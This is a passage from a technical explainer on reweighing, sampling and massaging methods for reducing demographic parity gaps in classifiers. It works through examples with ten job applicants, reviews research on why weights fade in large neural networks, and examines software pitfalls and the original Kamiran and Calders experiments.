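| Disadvantaged group, unfavourable label | 12 | 10 | 0.83 |
| Advantaged group, favourable label | 12 | 10 | 0.83 |
| Advantaged group, unfavourable label | 8 | 10 | 1.25 |

The parity gap falls from 20 points to zero. In uniform sampling, all the records in a cell have the same chance of being drawn. Kamiran and Calders' pseudocode draws all ten records for each cell at random with replacement, which discards more data than the table shows. On average, only about 7 of the 12 records in a large cell are drawn. Even the small cells, which are supposed to grow, lose about 2 of their 8 records. The new table still has 40 rows, but they come from only about 26 different people.

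A less wasteful version keeps all the records in the small cells, adds two random duplicates to each of those cells, and removes two random records from each large cell. This gives the same cell sizes and loses only four people. It also fits the article's description of the method, which duplicates records to enlarge a cell or skips them to shrink it, so there seems to be little reason to prefer the other version.

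### Preferential sampling and massaging

Preferential sampling produces the same cell sizes but does not choose the records at random. Kamiran and Calders assume that discrimination mostly affects borderline cases, since an outstanding candidate may get the job despite prejudice and a hopeless one would not get it anyway. To find the borderline cases, the developer trains a ranker, a classifier that gives each record a probability of having the favourable label. The procedure is then:

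1. Score every training record with the ranker.
2. Sort each cell so that the borderline records come first. For favourable labels these are the records with the lowest scores, and for unfavourable labels those with the highest.
3. If a cell is too large, remove records from the top of its list.
4. If a cell is too small, copy the record at the top, move it and its copy to the bottom, and repeat until the cell is large enough.

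Moving the copies to the bottom spreads the duplication over many records. In a cell with a weight of 2.2, every record appears twice before the most borderline fifth appear a third time.

The last sampling step in the published pseudocode, which enlarges the advantaged group's unfavourable cell, contains a misprint. It subtracts the rounded-down weight of the disadvantaged group's unfavourable cell instead of the advantaged group's. In the 40-record example, a program that followed the pseudocode literally would sample ten extra records instead of two. Checking the cell sizes after sampling would reveal the error.

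Massaging uses the same kind of ranker but changes labels. It gives the favourable label to the highest-scoring rejected members of the disadvantaged group and takes it away from the same number of lowest-scoring accepted members of the advantaged group. For the job applicants, one such swap raises the women's rate by 1 / (number of women) and lowers the men's by 1 / (number of men). The number of swaps that closes the gap is therefore

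M = parity gap × (number of women) × (number of men) / (number of records)

For the ten applicants, M = 0.4 × 5 × 5 / 10 = 1, so one swap is enough. If M is not a whole number, Kamiran and Calders round it up, which leaves a slightly negative gap. Their formula for the smallest loss of accuracy implies that fewer label changes could not close the gap while keeping the total number of favourable labels the same.

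Kamiran and Calders used naive Bayes to score the ten applicants. The table shows the four whom preferential sampling or massaging affects.

| Applicant | Score | Preferential sampling | Massaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (man, hired) | 69% | Remove | Change to rejected |
| 5 (man, rejected) | 30% | Copy | Leave unchanged |
| 7 (woman, rejected) | 40% | Remove | Change to hired |
| 8 (woman, hired) | 76% | Copy | Leave unchanged |

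Preferential sampling removes the records of the same two people whose labels massaging changes. Apart from rounding, the two methods always select the same records if they use the same ranker, because M is also the number of records by which each cell is too large or too small.

Massaging a large dataset changes many labels. Closing the 19.45-point gap in the Census Income data takes about 2,100 swaps, which change almost 9% of the labels. In 2011, Luong, Ruggieri and Turini proposed a related method that changes labels until similar people are treated alike. Kamiran and Calders think the resulting data might be legally preferable, but say it is unclear whether a classifier trained on them would be free of discrimination.

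### Choosing between the methods

Weights are the first choice if the learning algorithm accepts them. They keep every record and label, need no ranker, and add no randomness, so two developers with the same data will get the same weights.

Uniform sampling works with any algorithm, but the resulting classifier depends on which records are drawn. A developer should repeat the sampling several times and report how much the results vary. Copies can also undermine safeguards against overfitting, which means learning accidental details of the training data. Many tree algorithms require a minimum number of records at the end of each branch, for example 20. If one person's record has a weight of 60, sampling produces 60 copies of it, and the tree could form a branch for that person alone.

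Preferential sampling avoids most of the randomness but changes the mix of people within each cell. Weighting changes only the proportions of the cells, and uniform sampling preserves the mix within each cell on average. Preferential sampling removes the rejected women who looked most like good candidates, so the remaining rejected women look weaker than the original group. It also depends on a ranker trained on the biased labels. A very flexible ranker might score almost every training record near 0% or 100%, which would make it useless for finding borderline cases.

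Massaging alters the data most. After the swap, applicant 4's record falsely lists him as rejected by the employers, which an organisation may find hard to justify to him or to a regulator. But massaging keeps the number of records the same, works with any algorithm and, unlike the other methods, works when a cell is empty.

The choice can matter, for example, with nearest-neighbour classifiers. A one-nearest-neighbour classifier predicts the label of the training record most similar to the new case and ignores weights. If applicant 5 is the closest match, the prediction is "rejected" whether his weight is 2 or 0.01. Removing his record can change the prediction, because the classifier then uses the next closest record. Changing his label also changes the prediction, but adding copies of his record does not.

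With three neighbours, weights can change the prediction if the algorithm uses them in the vote. If the neighbours are two rejected women and one hired woman, the rejected women have a combined weight of 1.33 and the hired woman has 1.5, so the prediction changes from "rejected" to "hired". Ionescu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which reweighing reduced several measures of bias for a decision tree but did not make a nearest-neighbour classifier fairer.

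### Why weights can fade in flexible models

Weights matter when a model can't fit every record, because they determine which mistakes add least to the training loss. A large neural network may be able to fit every training label exactly, and then there are no mistakes for the weights to affect.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, demonstrated this with networks that distinguish cats from dogs. They trained on 10,000 photographs and weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights had a large effect early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data they had no clear relationship to the share of test images classified as dogs. For a typical test image, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point. Removing training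 images from one class did change the predictions.

A short calculation shows why the effect fades. Let m be a record's margin, the strength of the model's score in favour of the correct label. When m is large, the penalty is about e^(−m), and multiplying it by a weight w gives

w × e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w))

A weight of 2 therefore has the same effect as reducing the margin by ln 2, or about 0.7. That reduction matters if the margin is 1 but hardly matters if it is 100. When a model can separate the classes perfectly, further training keeps increasing the margins, and the weights matter less and less.

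Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that if a straight boundary can separate the two classes, training a linear model converges to the boundary farthest from the nearest records on either side, whatever the weights. But their bound on the remaining distance to that boundary shrinks only in proportion to 1 / ln(t), where t is the number of training steps. Halving the bound requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million, so the weights can influence a model for a long time in practice. If the classes overlap, the weights permanently affect the boundary.

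In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) extended the theory to models that predict numbers and to weights that change during training. (ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary unweighted training.) They showed that very wide neural networks end up almost the same with or without weights. A common remedy is regularisation, which penalises large parameters and so stops the margins from growing indefinitely, but they found that it helps only if it is strong enough to make the model fit the training data noticeably worse.

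In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (2020), Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues ran the experiments closest to reweighing. They trained networks to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where hair colour correlates with gender, and gave all four combinations of hair colour and gender the same total weight. Like reweighing, this makes label and gender independent, but it also changes the group sizes. The smallest network had an error rate of 25.6% on the combination it classified worst. For large networks that fit the training data perfectly, this rate was above 60%, though their average error was lower. The large networks appear to have relied on features associated with gender and memorised the exceptions, such as blond men.

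Removing records from the larger cells worked much better. A large model trained on less than 5% of the data performed about as well as a small one trained on all of it. Sagawa and colleagues showed that weights can fail in large models. They measured error rates, not parity gaps, so their results don't show how large a parity gap would remain.

More recent work has found similar results. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) reports that copying rare records often helps very flexible models as little as weighting them does. This suggests that only the removals in uniform sampling have a lasting effect. A small study, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), again found that the effect of weights disappeared during long training, while traditional models still responded to them. *Thumb on the Scale*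 (2025) cites research showing that a modified loss function can overcome the problem.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, explain why weights help at first. They trained a network to recognise four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with only 10. Without weights, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40 but began to distinguish the two rare ones only around step 183. With weights, it had made similar progress on all the distinctions by step 70. Their mathematical model reaches the same final solution with or without weights, so the weights change only the order in which it learns.

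Weights can still affect models trained on the tables of personal data on which developers normally use reweighing, because people with similar records often have different outcomes and a modest model can't fit them all. Ionescu and colleagues tested a small neural network on 7,000 simulated patients. In one of their conditions, weighting raised the share of cases that the network missed in a high-risk minority by 5.8 percentage points, compared with 6.1 points for logistic regression and between 3.9 and 5.0 points for tree-based models. The increase was unwelcome, but it shows that the weights affected the network.

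Decision trees grown without limit can have the same problem as neural networks. Once all the records at the end of a branch have the same label, positive weights cannot change the prediction there, although they may still influence which tests the tree uses.

A training accuracy close to 100% is therefore a warning sign. The developer can stop training earlier, use stronger regularisation or remove records instead of weighting them. Byrd and Lipton point out that the first two remedies have a drawback, because they make the effect of the weights depend on unrelated settings.

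### What the software does

IBM's Python library AI Fairness 360 (AIF360) implements reweighing in the strict sense. It calculates one factor for each of the four cells and multiplies the records' existing weights by these factors, so applying the same factors twice by mistake would give each hired woman in the table of applicants a weight of 2.25 instead of 1.5. It doesn't resample or change labels or other attributes. The user has to name a privileged and an unprivileged group, although the formula treats both alike.

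A second version works with scikit-learn, a popular Python library for machine learning. According to the AIF360 documentation, it returns the unchanged data and a separate list of weights. Scikit-learn requires such a step to return only the data, so this version does not work in an ordinary pipeline, and AIF360 provides a wrapper called ReweighingMeta as a workaround. Unless the user chooses particular sensitive attributes, the second version combines all of those in the dataset, which can produce many small cells without the user noticing.

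In *BiMi Sheets*, Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025) checked what users could learn from the online documentation of several fairness libraries. For reweighing in AIF360, they could not find which definition of fairness the method is meant to satisfy or whether it guarantees a result. A user who wants equalized odds could easily choose reweighing by mistake.

Wiśniewski and Biecek (2021) describe *fairmodels*, an R package that offers weighting, uniform sampling and preferential sampling. It does not train a ranker for preferential sampling, so the user must choose a suitable model and supply the probabilities. One of its functions returns the data with the weights in an extra column. This is convenient but risky, because a model that uses every column as an input will also use the weights. In the table of applicants, each weight belongs to only one cell and so reveals the label. The model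 would seem perfect in training but fail on new applicants, who have no weights.

A more common mistake is that the weights never reach the learning algorithm, because the developer forgets to pass them on or an intermediate step drops them. The program still runs without an error message. A simple test is to train a logistic regression with sex as its only input. For the ten applicants, it should predict a hiring probability of 60% for both men and women. If it predicts 80% for men and 40% for women, the weights are missing. The developer should then train the actual model with and without weights, since identical predictions would mean that the weights have no effect on it.

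The most serious mistake with resampling is doing it before splitting the data into training and test sets, because copies of the same person's record can then end up in both. In ten-fold cross-validation, if a record appears twice, the chance is about 90% that one copy is in the training data when the other is being tested. A one-nearest-neighbour classifier would find the identical record and predict the label correctly, so its accuracy would look much better than it is.

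## Whether balanced training data gives balanced predictions

Reweighing removes the parity gap from the training data, but the gap that matters is the one in the predictions for new applicants. Kamiran and Calders write that since the classifier learns from data without discrimination, "it is likely that its predictions will be (more) discrimination-free as well". They support this claim with experiments rather than a proof.

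Islam, Fariha and colleagues (2022), in *Through the Data Management Lens*, make explicit what the sentence takes for granted, namely that the predictions come reasonably close to the actual labels. The argument then has three steps:

1. The weights make the label Y independent of the sensitive attribute S in the training data.
2. The classifier's predictions Ŷ approximate Y.
3. Therefore Ŷ will be independent of S when an organisation uses the classifier.

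Zhang, Wu and Wu (2017) write in *Achieving Non-Discrimination in Prediction* that all methods that clean the training data before learning rest on the fundamental assumption that balanced data will give balanced predictions. They find this plausible, but object that there is no guarantee of how likely balanced predictions are or how small the remaining gap will be.

Step 1 is true by algebra. Step 2 is weaker than it sounds, because a group's selection rate can differ from its base rate by as much as the classifier's error rate in that group. If a classifier is wrong about 15% of the men and 15% of the women, it could select 15 points too many men and 15 points too few women, leaving a 30-point gap between their selection rates even when the data are balanced.

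A stricter version of the argument does work. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020), a paper on weighting records for text classification, contains a short proof, which starts by splitting each group's selection rate by label:

P(Ŷ = 1 | S = s) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = s) × P(Y = 1 | S = s) + P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, S = s) × P(Y = 0 | S = s)

A group's selection rate is determined by its true positive rate, false positive rate and base rate, so if each of these is the same in every group, the selection rates are equal. Equalized odds and equal base rates together therefore imply demographic parity. Reweighing equalises the base rates only in the weighted data, and it does not ensure equalized odds. Either shortfall alone can leave a gap between the groups' selection rates.

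### New applicants arrive without weights

The weights apply only during training. Suppose a classifier reproduces the labels of all ten job applicants. In the weighted data, it selects 60% of the men and 60% of the women, so its parity gap is zero. Among the real applicants, the gap is still 40 points. Large neural networks that fit every training label come close to this case on their training data, and the effect of the weights fades in them.

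Weighting also changes how common each feature is in a group. Three of the five women applied for jobs in education, but weighting reduces their share from 60% to 40%. The classifier therefore learns from data in which a smaller share of women apply to education than really do. This remains a problem even if the old labels were biased and the weighted ones are closer to the truth, because the next women to apply will still have the features of women in the real population.

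The size of the effect follows from the base rates and the error rates. Let b be the overall rate of favourable labels, and let b_m and b_w be the base rates of men and women. For each group s, let

d_s = TPR_s − FPR_s

be its true positive rate minus its false positive rate, which measures how well the classifier separates the group's favourable cases from its unfavourable ones. Everyone in a cell has the same weight, so weighting does not change a given classifier's true or false positive rate in either group. It changes only the mix of favourable and unfavourable cases:

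selection rate in the weighted data = FPR_s + b × d_s

selection rate in use = FPR_s + b_s × d_s

The two rates differ by (b_s − b) × d_s. Subtracting the women's rate from the men's gives the general formula:

gap in use = gap in the weighted data + (b_m − b) × d_m + (b − b_w) × d_w

If men have the higher base rate and the classifier is better than chance in both groups, both added terms are positive. A classifier with no gap in the weighted data must therefore have a gap in use. To achieve parity in use, it would have to favour women in the weighted data.

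When the error rates are the same for men and women, the weighted gap is zero, and the gap in use is (TPR − FPR) × (b_m − b_w), as it was for the bank's mortgage applicants. With a true positive rate of 0.9, a false positive rate of 0.1, and base rates of 0.8 for men, 0.4 for women and 0.6 overall, the classifier selects 58% of each group in the weighted data. In use it selects 74% of the men and 42% of the women, a gap of 32 points. A much worse classifier, with a true positive rate of 0.6 and a false positive rate of 0.4, would leave a gap of only 8 points. The better the predictions approximate the labels, as step 2 requires, the closer the gap in use comes to the original 40 points.

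The rule that rejects everyone who applied to education illustrates all the terms of the formula. It selects every man, so d_m is zero, and it makes no mistakes about women, so d_w is 1. In the weighted data it selects 60% of the women, which leaves a gap of 40 points. When the rule is used, the gap is 40 + 0 + 20 = 60 points.

Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, study what happens to a classifier's fairness when the population changes. One such change is "label shift", in which the base rates change but, within each group, people with the same label keep the same distribution of features. Going from the weighted data to the real applicants is a label shift. Chen and colleagues prove that a fixed classifier's parity gap cannot change unless the population does. Reweighing changes the population whenever the groups' base rates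 differ, and the population can also change over time. Using American census data, they show that a classifier trained on incomes from 2014 can have a larger parity gap and lower accuracy on data from 2018.

Massaging avoids this problem because it changes only the labels. Everyone's features, group and weight stay the same, so a classifier has the same parity gap on the massaged records as on the original ones. A classifier that reproduced the massaged labels of the ten applicants would select three men and three women. This fits the conclusion of Zhang and colleagues that methods that modify the training data should change only the labels to guarantee predictions without discrimination. They add that even then, the classifier's own errors can bring a gap back.

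Chance also matters, because the weights balance a sample and not the population from which it came. Zhang and colleagues prove that the gap in a random sample of n people, n_m of them men and n_w women, lies within t of the population's gap with a probability of more than

1 − 4 × exp(−t² × n_m × n_w / n)

For 1,000 people in two equal groups, this bound guarantees with 95% probability only that the two gaps are within about 13 points of each other. For the group sizes in Census Income, the figure is about 2 points. The actual difference is usually smaller than the bound, but weights computed from a few hundred records may still leave a noticeable gap in the population's labels.

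### Predictions depend on features

A classifier predicts a new applicant's label from features alone, and these may be linked to sex even when the label is not. Suppose a weighted training set has 200 men and 200 women, half of each group has the favourable label, and the only feature is whether someone has experience in the industry.

| Group and label | Experienced | Not experienced |
|---|---|---|
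| Men, favourable | 90 | 10 |
| Men, unfavourable | 50 | 50 |
| Women, favourable | 50 | 50 |
| Women, unfavourable | 10 | 90 |

The base rate is 50% in both groups, so the data are balanced. Of the 200 people with experience, 140 have the favourable label, compared with 60 of the 200 people without it. The most accurate rule therefore selects everyone with experience. It selects 70% of the men and 30% of the women, a parity gap of 40 points.

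Adding sex as an input does not balance the predictions. The favourable label goes to 64% of the experienced men and 83% of the experienced women, but 17% of the inexperienced men and 36% of the inexperienced women. The most accurate rule based on these two inputs therefore still predicts the favourable label for everyone with experience and the unfavourable label for everyone without it.

The gap arises because experience is more common among men than among women with the same label. The true positive rate is 90% for men and 50% for women, and the false positive rates are 50% and 10%. In balanced data the gap depends only on these differences:

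gap in the weighted data = b × (TPR_m − TPR_w) + (1 − b) × (FPR_m − FPR_w)

Here it is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. If these 400 people were the original, unweighted applicants, every weight would be 1 and reweighing would not change the data.

The weights cannot correct such a link, because everyone in a cell gets the same weight, which leaves the mix of features within the cell unchanged. If men and women with the same label have the same distribution of features, a classifier that uses only those features has the same true positive rate for men and women and the same false positive rate, so the weighted gap is zero. A developer can roughly check this condition by comparing the features of hired men with those of hired women, and the features of rejected men with those of rejected women. But the condition is strict, and the number of comparisons grows with the number of features.

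Islam and colleagues point out that it is hard for any method that treats the data before training to enforce conditions such as equalized odds, because no one can know at that stage how correct the predictions will be.

### How the weights move an ideal model

Reweighing still has a definite effect, and it is easiest to see when S is one of the inputs. Imagine an ideal model that gives each applicant the exact probability p of having the favourable label, given their features and sex. The odds are p / (1 − p). Weighting multiplies the favourable cases in group s by W(s, 1) and the unfavourable ones by W(s, 0), so it multiplies the odds by

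W(s, 1) / W(s, 0) = (odds of the overall rate) / (odds of the group's base rate)

With logit standing for the natural logarithm of the odds, the multiplication becomes an addition:

new log-odds = old log-odds + logit P(Y = 1) − logit P(Y = 1 | S = s)

Ionescu and colleagues give this shift for a logistic regression that includes group membership. They note that it holds in large samples if the model has the correct form and is trained without a penalty on large coefficients. It also holds for any other model that learns the weighted probabilities exactly.

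For the ten applicants, reweighing multiplies the odds by 1.5 / 0.67 = 2.25 for women and by 0.75 / 2 = 0.375 for men, which shifts the log-odds by +0.81 and −0.98. An original probability of 50% becomes 69% for a woman and 27% for a man.

If S is an input and the model is ideal, a developer could get the same decisions without retraining, by keeping the original model and using a different threshold for each group. The weighted model selects people whose new probability is at least 50%, which corresponds to an original probability of at least 0.31 for women and 0.73 for men. Treating the weights as penalties for mistakes gives the same thresholds. If the overall rate of favourable labels is 50%, each threshold equals the group's own base rate, so the model selects people whose chances are above average for their group.

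Kamiran and Calders examine classifiers with separate cut-offs for the two groups, but only as a theoretical benchmark, because the decisions depend on the sensitive attribute S. Reweighing the data while keeping sex as an input has much the same effect, but less visibly. This could matter in court, for example under the American ban on using different cut-offs by race or sex in employment tests.

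Separate thresholds are the right kind of tool for demographic parity. According to *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity* (2024), the most accurate classifier that keeps the gap below a chosen limit uses these thresholds on the true probabilities:

1/2 + t / (2 × group's share of the population) for the advantaged group

1/2 − t / (2 × group's share of the population) for the disadvantaged group

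For two equal groups, the thresholds are 50% plus t and 50% minus t. The developer chooses t so that the gap reaches the limit, which requires knowing how the probabilities are distributed in each group. Reweighing sets its thresholds from the base rates alone, so it can close the gap exactly only by coincidence.

Different weights would do better than Kamiran and Calders's. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024) warns that making a dataset satisfy a fairness criterion does not guarantee fair outcomes, and it derives cell weights that lead to the best classifier within a given limit on disparity. If H is the optimal threshold for a group, the group's favourable records get a weight of 1 − H and its unfavourable ones a weight of H. An ideal model trained on these records selects exactly the people in the group whose original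 probability of a favourable label is above H.

These weights usually do not balance the training data. Suppose the optimal thresholds were 60% for men and 40% for women, and the base rates were 80% and 40%. The weighted base rates would then be about 73% for men and 50% for women. Training data that lead to equal selection rates can therefore have a large parity gap. This approach also requires the developer to estimate the probabilities and search for the thresholds first, whereas reweighing needs only four counts.

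### Equal average scores in logistic regression

Real models are not ideal, but logistic regression offers one exact guarantee. Suppose the inputs include a column for sex, with 1 for women and 0 for men, and the training does not penalise large coefficients. Then, in each group, the weighted average of the predicted probabilities equals the weighted base rate, which is 60% for the ten applicants. This holds because training is complete when the pulls of all the records, each equal to weight × (label − p), add up to zero, and including the sex column means they must also add up to zero among the women and among the men separately.

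*FairBalance* (Yu, Chakraborty and Menzies, 2021) derives the same equation for each group by assuming that the groups' data are independent of one another. This assumption is unnecessary if the model includes an indicator for each group. A penalty on large coefficients, which scikit-learn applies by default, makes the equality only approximate.

Groups with equal average scores can still be selected at different rates. Suppose every man has a score of 60%, while half of the women have 80% and the other half 40%. Both averages are 60%, but with a threshold of 50% the classifier selects all the men and only half of the women. A guarantee of equal averages would therefore be more useful to an organisation that uses the scores directly, for example to set an interest rate, than to one that turns them into yes-or-no decisions.

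Even the averages are equal only across the weighted training records. Without the weights, favourable cases are a larger share of the men's records and a smaller share of the women's. If favourable cases score higher on average in both groups, the men's average score rises above 60% and the women's falls below it.

The guarantee does not extend to equalized odds either. Yu and colleagues analyse versions of the true and false positive rates that average the scores instead of counting decisions. They show that these rates can be the same in every group only if the weighted base rates are equal. Reweighing meets this condition, but it is not sufficient. Even the sum of the two rates is guaranteed to be equal across groups only if the weighted base rate is 50%, and reweighing keeps it at the overall rate, which may not be 50%.

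### When the gap shrinks, vanishes or reverses

Two populations with the same base rates get the same weights, but the effect on the gap can be very different. The table shows four invented populations, each half men and half women. Each has a base rate of 70% for men and 30% for women, so the overall rate is 50%. Sex is an input and the model is ideal. Reweighing therefore raises the men's threshold from 50% to 70% and lowers the women's from 50% to 30%.

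| Men's probabilities | Women's probabilities | Gap before (points) | Gap after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of men at 100%, 30% at 0% | 30% of women at 100%, 70% at 0% | 40 | 40 |
| 56% of men at 81%, 44% at 56% | 44% of women at 44%, 56% at 19% | 100 | 12 |
| 50% of men at 85%, 50% at 55% | 50% of women at 45%, 50% at 15% | 100 | 0 |
| 25% of men at 94%, 75% at 62% | 75% of women at 38%, 25% at 6% | 100 | −50 |

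When the features determine the label completely, reweighing changes no predictions, because nobody's probability lies between the old and new thresholds. In the other three populations, the original model selects all the men and none of the women, because every man has a better than even chance of a positive label and no woman does.

The gap shrinks to 12 points in the population where men and women with the same label have the same distribution of features. Sex then doesn't help the weighted model predict the label, and the model has a true positive rate of 65% and a false positive rate of 35% in both groups. Reweighing therefore achieves equalized odds, but these equal rates leave a parity gap because the share of positive labels differs between men and women. The gap is the difference between the two rates, 0.3, times the difference in the share of positive labels, 0.4. Ionescu and colleagues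 simulated a similar case, in which reweighing roughly halved the gap.

The gap disappears when the same share of each group is above its new threshold. This happens in the population where the probabilities lie symmetrically around each group's average, so that half of the men and half of the women are above it. On the weighted data, this model favours women by about 14 points, and returning to the real base rates cancels that advantage.

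The gap reverses when a larger share of the women than of the men is above the new threshold. This happens here because a few men with very high probabilities raise the men's average, so that three quarters of the men are below it, while a few women with very low probabilities lower the women's average.

For an ideal model with S as an input, reweighing cannot increase the signed gap. The threshold rises for men, who have the higher base rate, and falls for women, so the model cannot select more men or fewer women than before. But the gap can become negative, as it does in the population where it ends at −50 points, and in other populations the reversed gap could be larger than the original.

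### Leaving the sensitive attribute out

If the finished classifier does not use S, as Kamiran and Calders require, a man and a woman with the same features always get the same prediction, and the classifier cannot apply separate thresholds for men and women. The weights can influence its predictions only through features that are more common in one group than in the other.

At any given combination of features, weighting multiplies the odds by

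(average weight of the favourable records) / (average weight of the unfavourable records)

where both averages include only people with those features. With the weights of the ten applicants, the odds rise by a factor of 2.25 if all these people are women and fall by a factor of 0.375 if all are men. In a mixed group the factor lies somewhere between. A man whose career looks like those of most women may therefore benefit from the weights, while a woman whose career looks like those of most men may lose.

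If the features reveal nothing about sex, any classifier that uses only those features selects men and women at the same rate, and reweighing is unnecessary. If they reveal sex completely, an ideal model again applies separate thresholds to men and women, even without the sex column. Most real datasets are somewhere between these extremes. Ionescu and colleagues, who kept group membership among the inputs, cite theoretical work suggesting that the effects of fairness methods are less predictable when decisions do not use the sensitive attribute.

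Sometimes the weights have no effect on the decisions. For example, a classifier for the ten applicants that uses only job type rejects the education applicants and selects everyone else, with or without the weights. All the board applicants had the same outcome, as did all the education applicants, so no positive weights can change those predictions. The healthcare applicants stay just above the threshold when the weights are applied, so the parity gap remains 60 points.

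If the classifier does not take the sensitive attribute S as an input, reweighing can even widen the gap between the groups' rates of positive predictions. Suppose 50 women and 50 men apply for jobs in three departments, and the classifier's only input is the department.

| Department | Women hired | Women rejected | Men hired | Men rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 12 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Sales | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
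| Support | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

The base rates are 40% for women and 80% for men, so the weights are the same as for the ten applicants. Without the weights, the best rule selects everyone who applied to design or sales, since the firm hired 12 of the 22 applicants in design. This rule selects 40% of the women and all of the men, a gap of 60 percentage points.

With the weights, the 12 women hired in design count as 18 people and the 10 men rejected there count as 20. The best rule therefore rejects everyone in design. It selects 16% of the women and 80% of the men, so the gap grows to 64 points. The rejected men have a large weight because the firm rejected few men overall. The model does not use sex as an input, so these men's rejections also count against the women in design.

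When S is left out, the gap shrinks only if the change in the women's selection rate is greater than the change in the men's, counting losses as negative. In the example, the women's rate falls by 24 points and the men's by 20, so the gap widens by 4 points. A developer can check this by training the model with and without weights, applying both versions to the same unweighted test records, and counting the men and women whose predictions change in each direction.

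## Testing the result: the original experiments

Because balanced training data do not guarantee balanced predictions, a developer has to measure the gap on people the classifier has not seen. Kamiran and Calders used ten-fold cross-validation. They computed the weights from nine parts of the data and tested the classifier on the unaltered tenth, repeating this until every part had been tested. They then pooled the predictions and compared them with the recorded labels. A developer who follows this procedure should train the same algorithm twice on each set of nine parts, once with the weights and once without.

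Pooling the predictions helps when a group is small. If one part contains only a few women, a single prediction could change that part's gap by many percentage points. The pooled gap covers everyone in the dataset, but it comes from ten slightly different classifiers, so a final classifier trained on all the records may have a slightly different gap.

The test data has to resemble the people who will apply. Kamiran and colleagues assume that applicants arrive one at a time and need an immediate decision, so nobody can rebalance them first. If a developer also weights the test data, the result looks better than it is. A classifier that reproduces the labels of all ten job applicants would then seem to have 100% accuracy and a parity gap of zero, but no classifier can achieve both for these ten people.

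### What to report

A developer should report each group's selection rate, true positive rate and false positive rate, because the parity gap and the accuracy are not enough to judge a classifier. For example, only the separate rates show whether a gap closed because the classifier accepted more women or because it rejected more men.

Each figure also needs a margin of error. For the parity gap, the usual 95% margin is

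1.96 × √(p_m × (1 − p_m) / n_m + p_w × (1 − p_w) / n_w)

where p_m and p_w are the selection rates of men and women, and n_m and n_w are the numbers of men and women tested. Suppose a classifier selects 50 of 200 men and 20 of 200 women. The gap is 15 points, with a margin of about 7 points either way. Error rates are less certain because they depend on fewer people. If 22 of the 200 women truly belong in the favourable class and the classifier finds about 60% of them, the margin is about 20 points. Software can do this work. The tutorial *De-biasing Classifiers with Themis-ml* describes a fairness library that computes confidence intervals for the gap by default.

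To test whether the weights made a difference, the developer should compare the two classifiers on the same people instead of checking whether their margins overlap. One way is to draw a new test set at random from the old one, with replacement, a thousand times. Each time, the developer calculates each classifier's gap and subtracts one from the other. The middle 95% of these differences gives a margin for the effect of the weights. This margin accounts only for chance in who is in the test set. To see how much the result depends on the training data, the developer has to repeat the whole procedure with different random splits.

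### The experiments of 2009 and 2012

In a 2009 workshop paper, Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy used ten-fold cross-validation on about a third of the Census Income data, where the initial gap was about 19 points. "Reweighing" in that paper meant drawing records at random, so they tested a form of sampling, not weights inside the learning algorithm.

The 2012 article is much broader. Kamiran and Calders used three datasets:

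- **Census Income** has 48,842 records. The task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, and the gap between men and women is 19.45 points.
- **The Dutch census of 2001** has 189,725 records, each standing for a group of inhabitants. Kamiran and Calders removed minors, people with unknown professions and some middle-level professions, which left 60,420. The task is to predict who has a high-level occupation.
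- **Communities and Crimes** has 1,994 records with 122 attributes. Each record describes an American community, and the task is to predict whether it has a major or minor level of violent crime.

Kamiran and Calders compared five ways of preparing the data: reweighing, uniform sampling, preferential sampling, and massaging with two different rankers. They trained naive Bayes, a decision tree, and nearest-neighbour classifiers with one, three and seven neighbours on each prepared dataset, giving 25 combinations. For comparison, they also trained the classifiers on the original data and on data without the sensitive attribute or the columns most correlated with it. They ran everything twice, once with classifiers that could use the sensitive attribute for predictions and once with classifiers that could not. Only the second version meets their own requirement that decisions should not depend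 on that attribute.

Most of the results appear only as points and lines in charts. The article's text gives exact figures for two combinations, both on Census Income, and the 2013 book chapter gives one more.

| Source | Classifier | Sex used for predictions | Preparation | Gap before → after (points) | Accuracy before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kamiran and Calders | Seven nearest neighbours | No | Preferential sampling | 17.93 → 0.11 | Not stated |
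| Kamiran and Calders | Decision tree | Yes | Preferential sampling | 16.48 → 3.32 | 86.05 → 84.3 |
| Kamiran and colleagues | Decision tree | No | Preprocessing, type not stated | 16.65 → 3.32 | 86.01 → 84.44 |

These reductions are large and come with a modest loss of accuracy, but reweighing produced none of them. The drop from 17.93 to 0.11 points is therefore not evidence of how much the weights can reduce the gap. The two decision tree results have the same final gap of 3.32 points, so they may come from closely related experiments and should not count as independent confirmation.

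Kamiran and Calders present the results for reweighing only in charts and in their description of those charts. They report that massaging and preferential sampling gave the best combinations of a small gap and high accuracy on Census Income. Reweighing and uniform sampling "fall behind Massaging but also show reasonable performance". When the classifiers could use sex for predictions, reweighing kept accuracy high. High accuracy alone is not much of an achievement, because a method that changed no predictions would keep accuracy highest.

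Almost all the combinations on Census Income did better than deleting sex and its correlated columns. Kamiran and Calders report similar results for the other two datasets, saying the gap fell considerably from about 40 points with very little loss of accuracy. Part of the fall on the Dutch census may come from withholding sex from the classifier, since deletion alone halved a decision tree's gap there.

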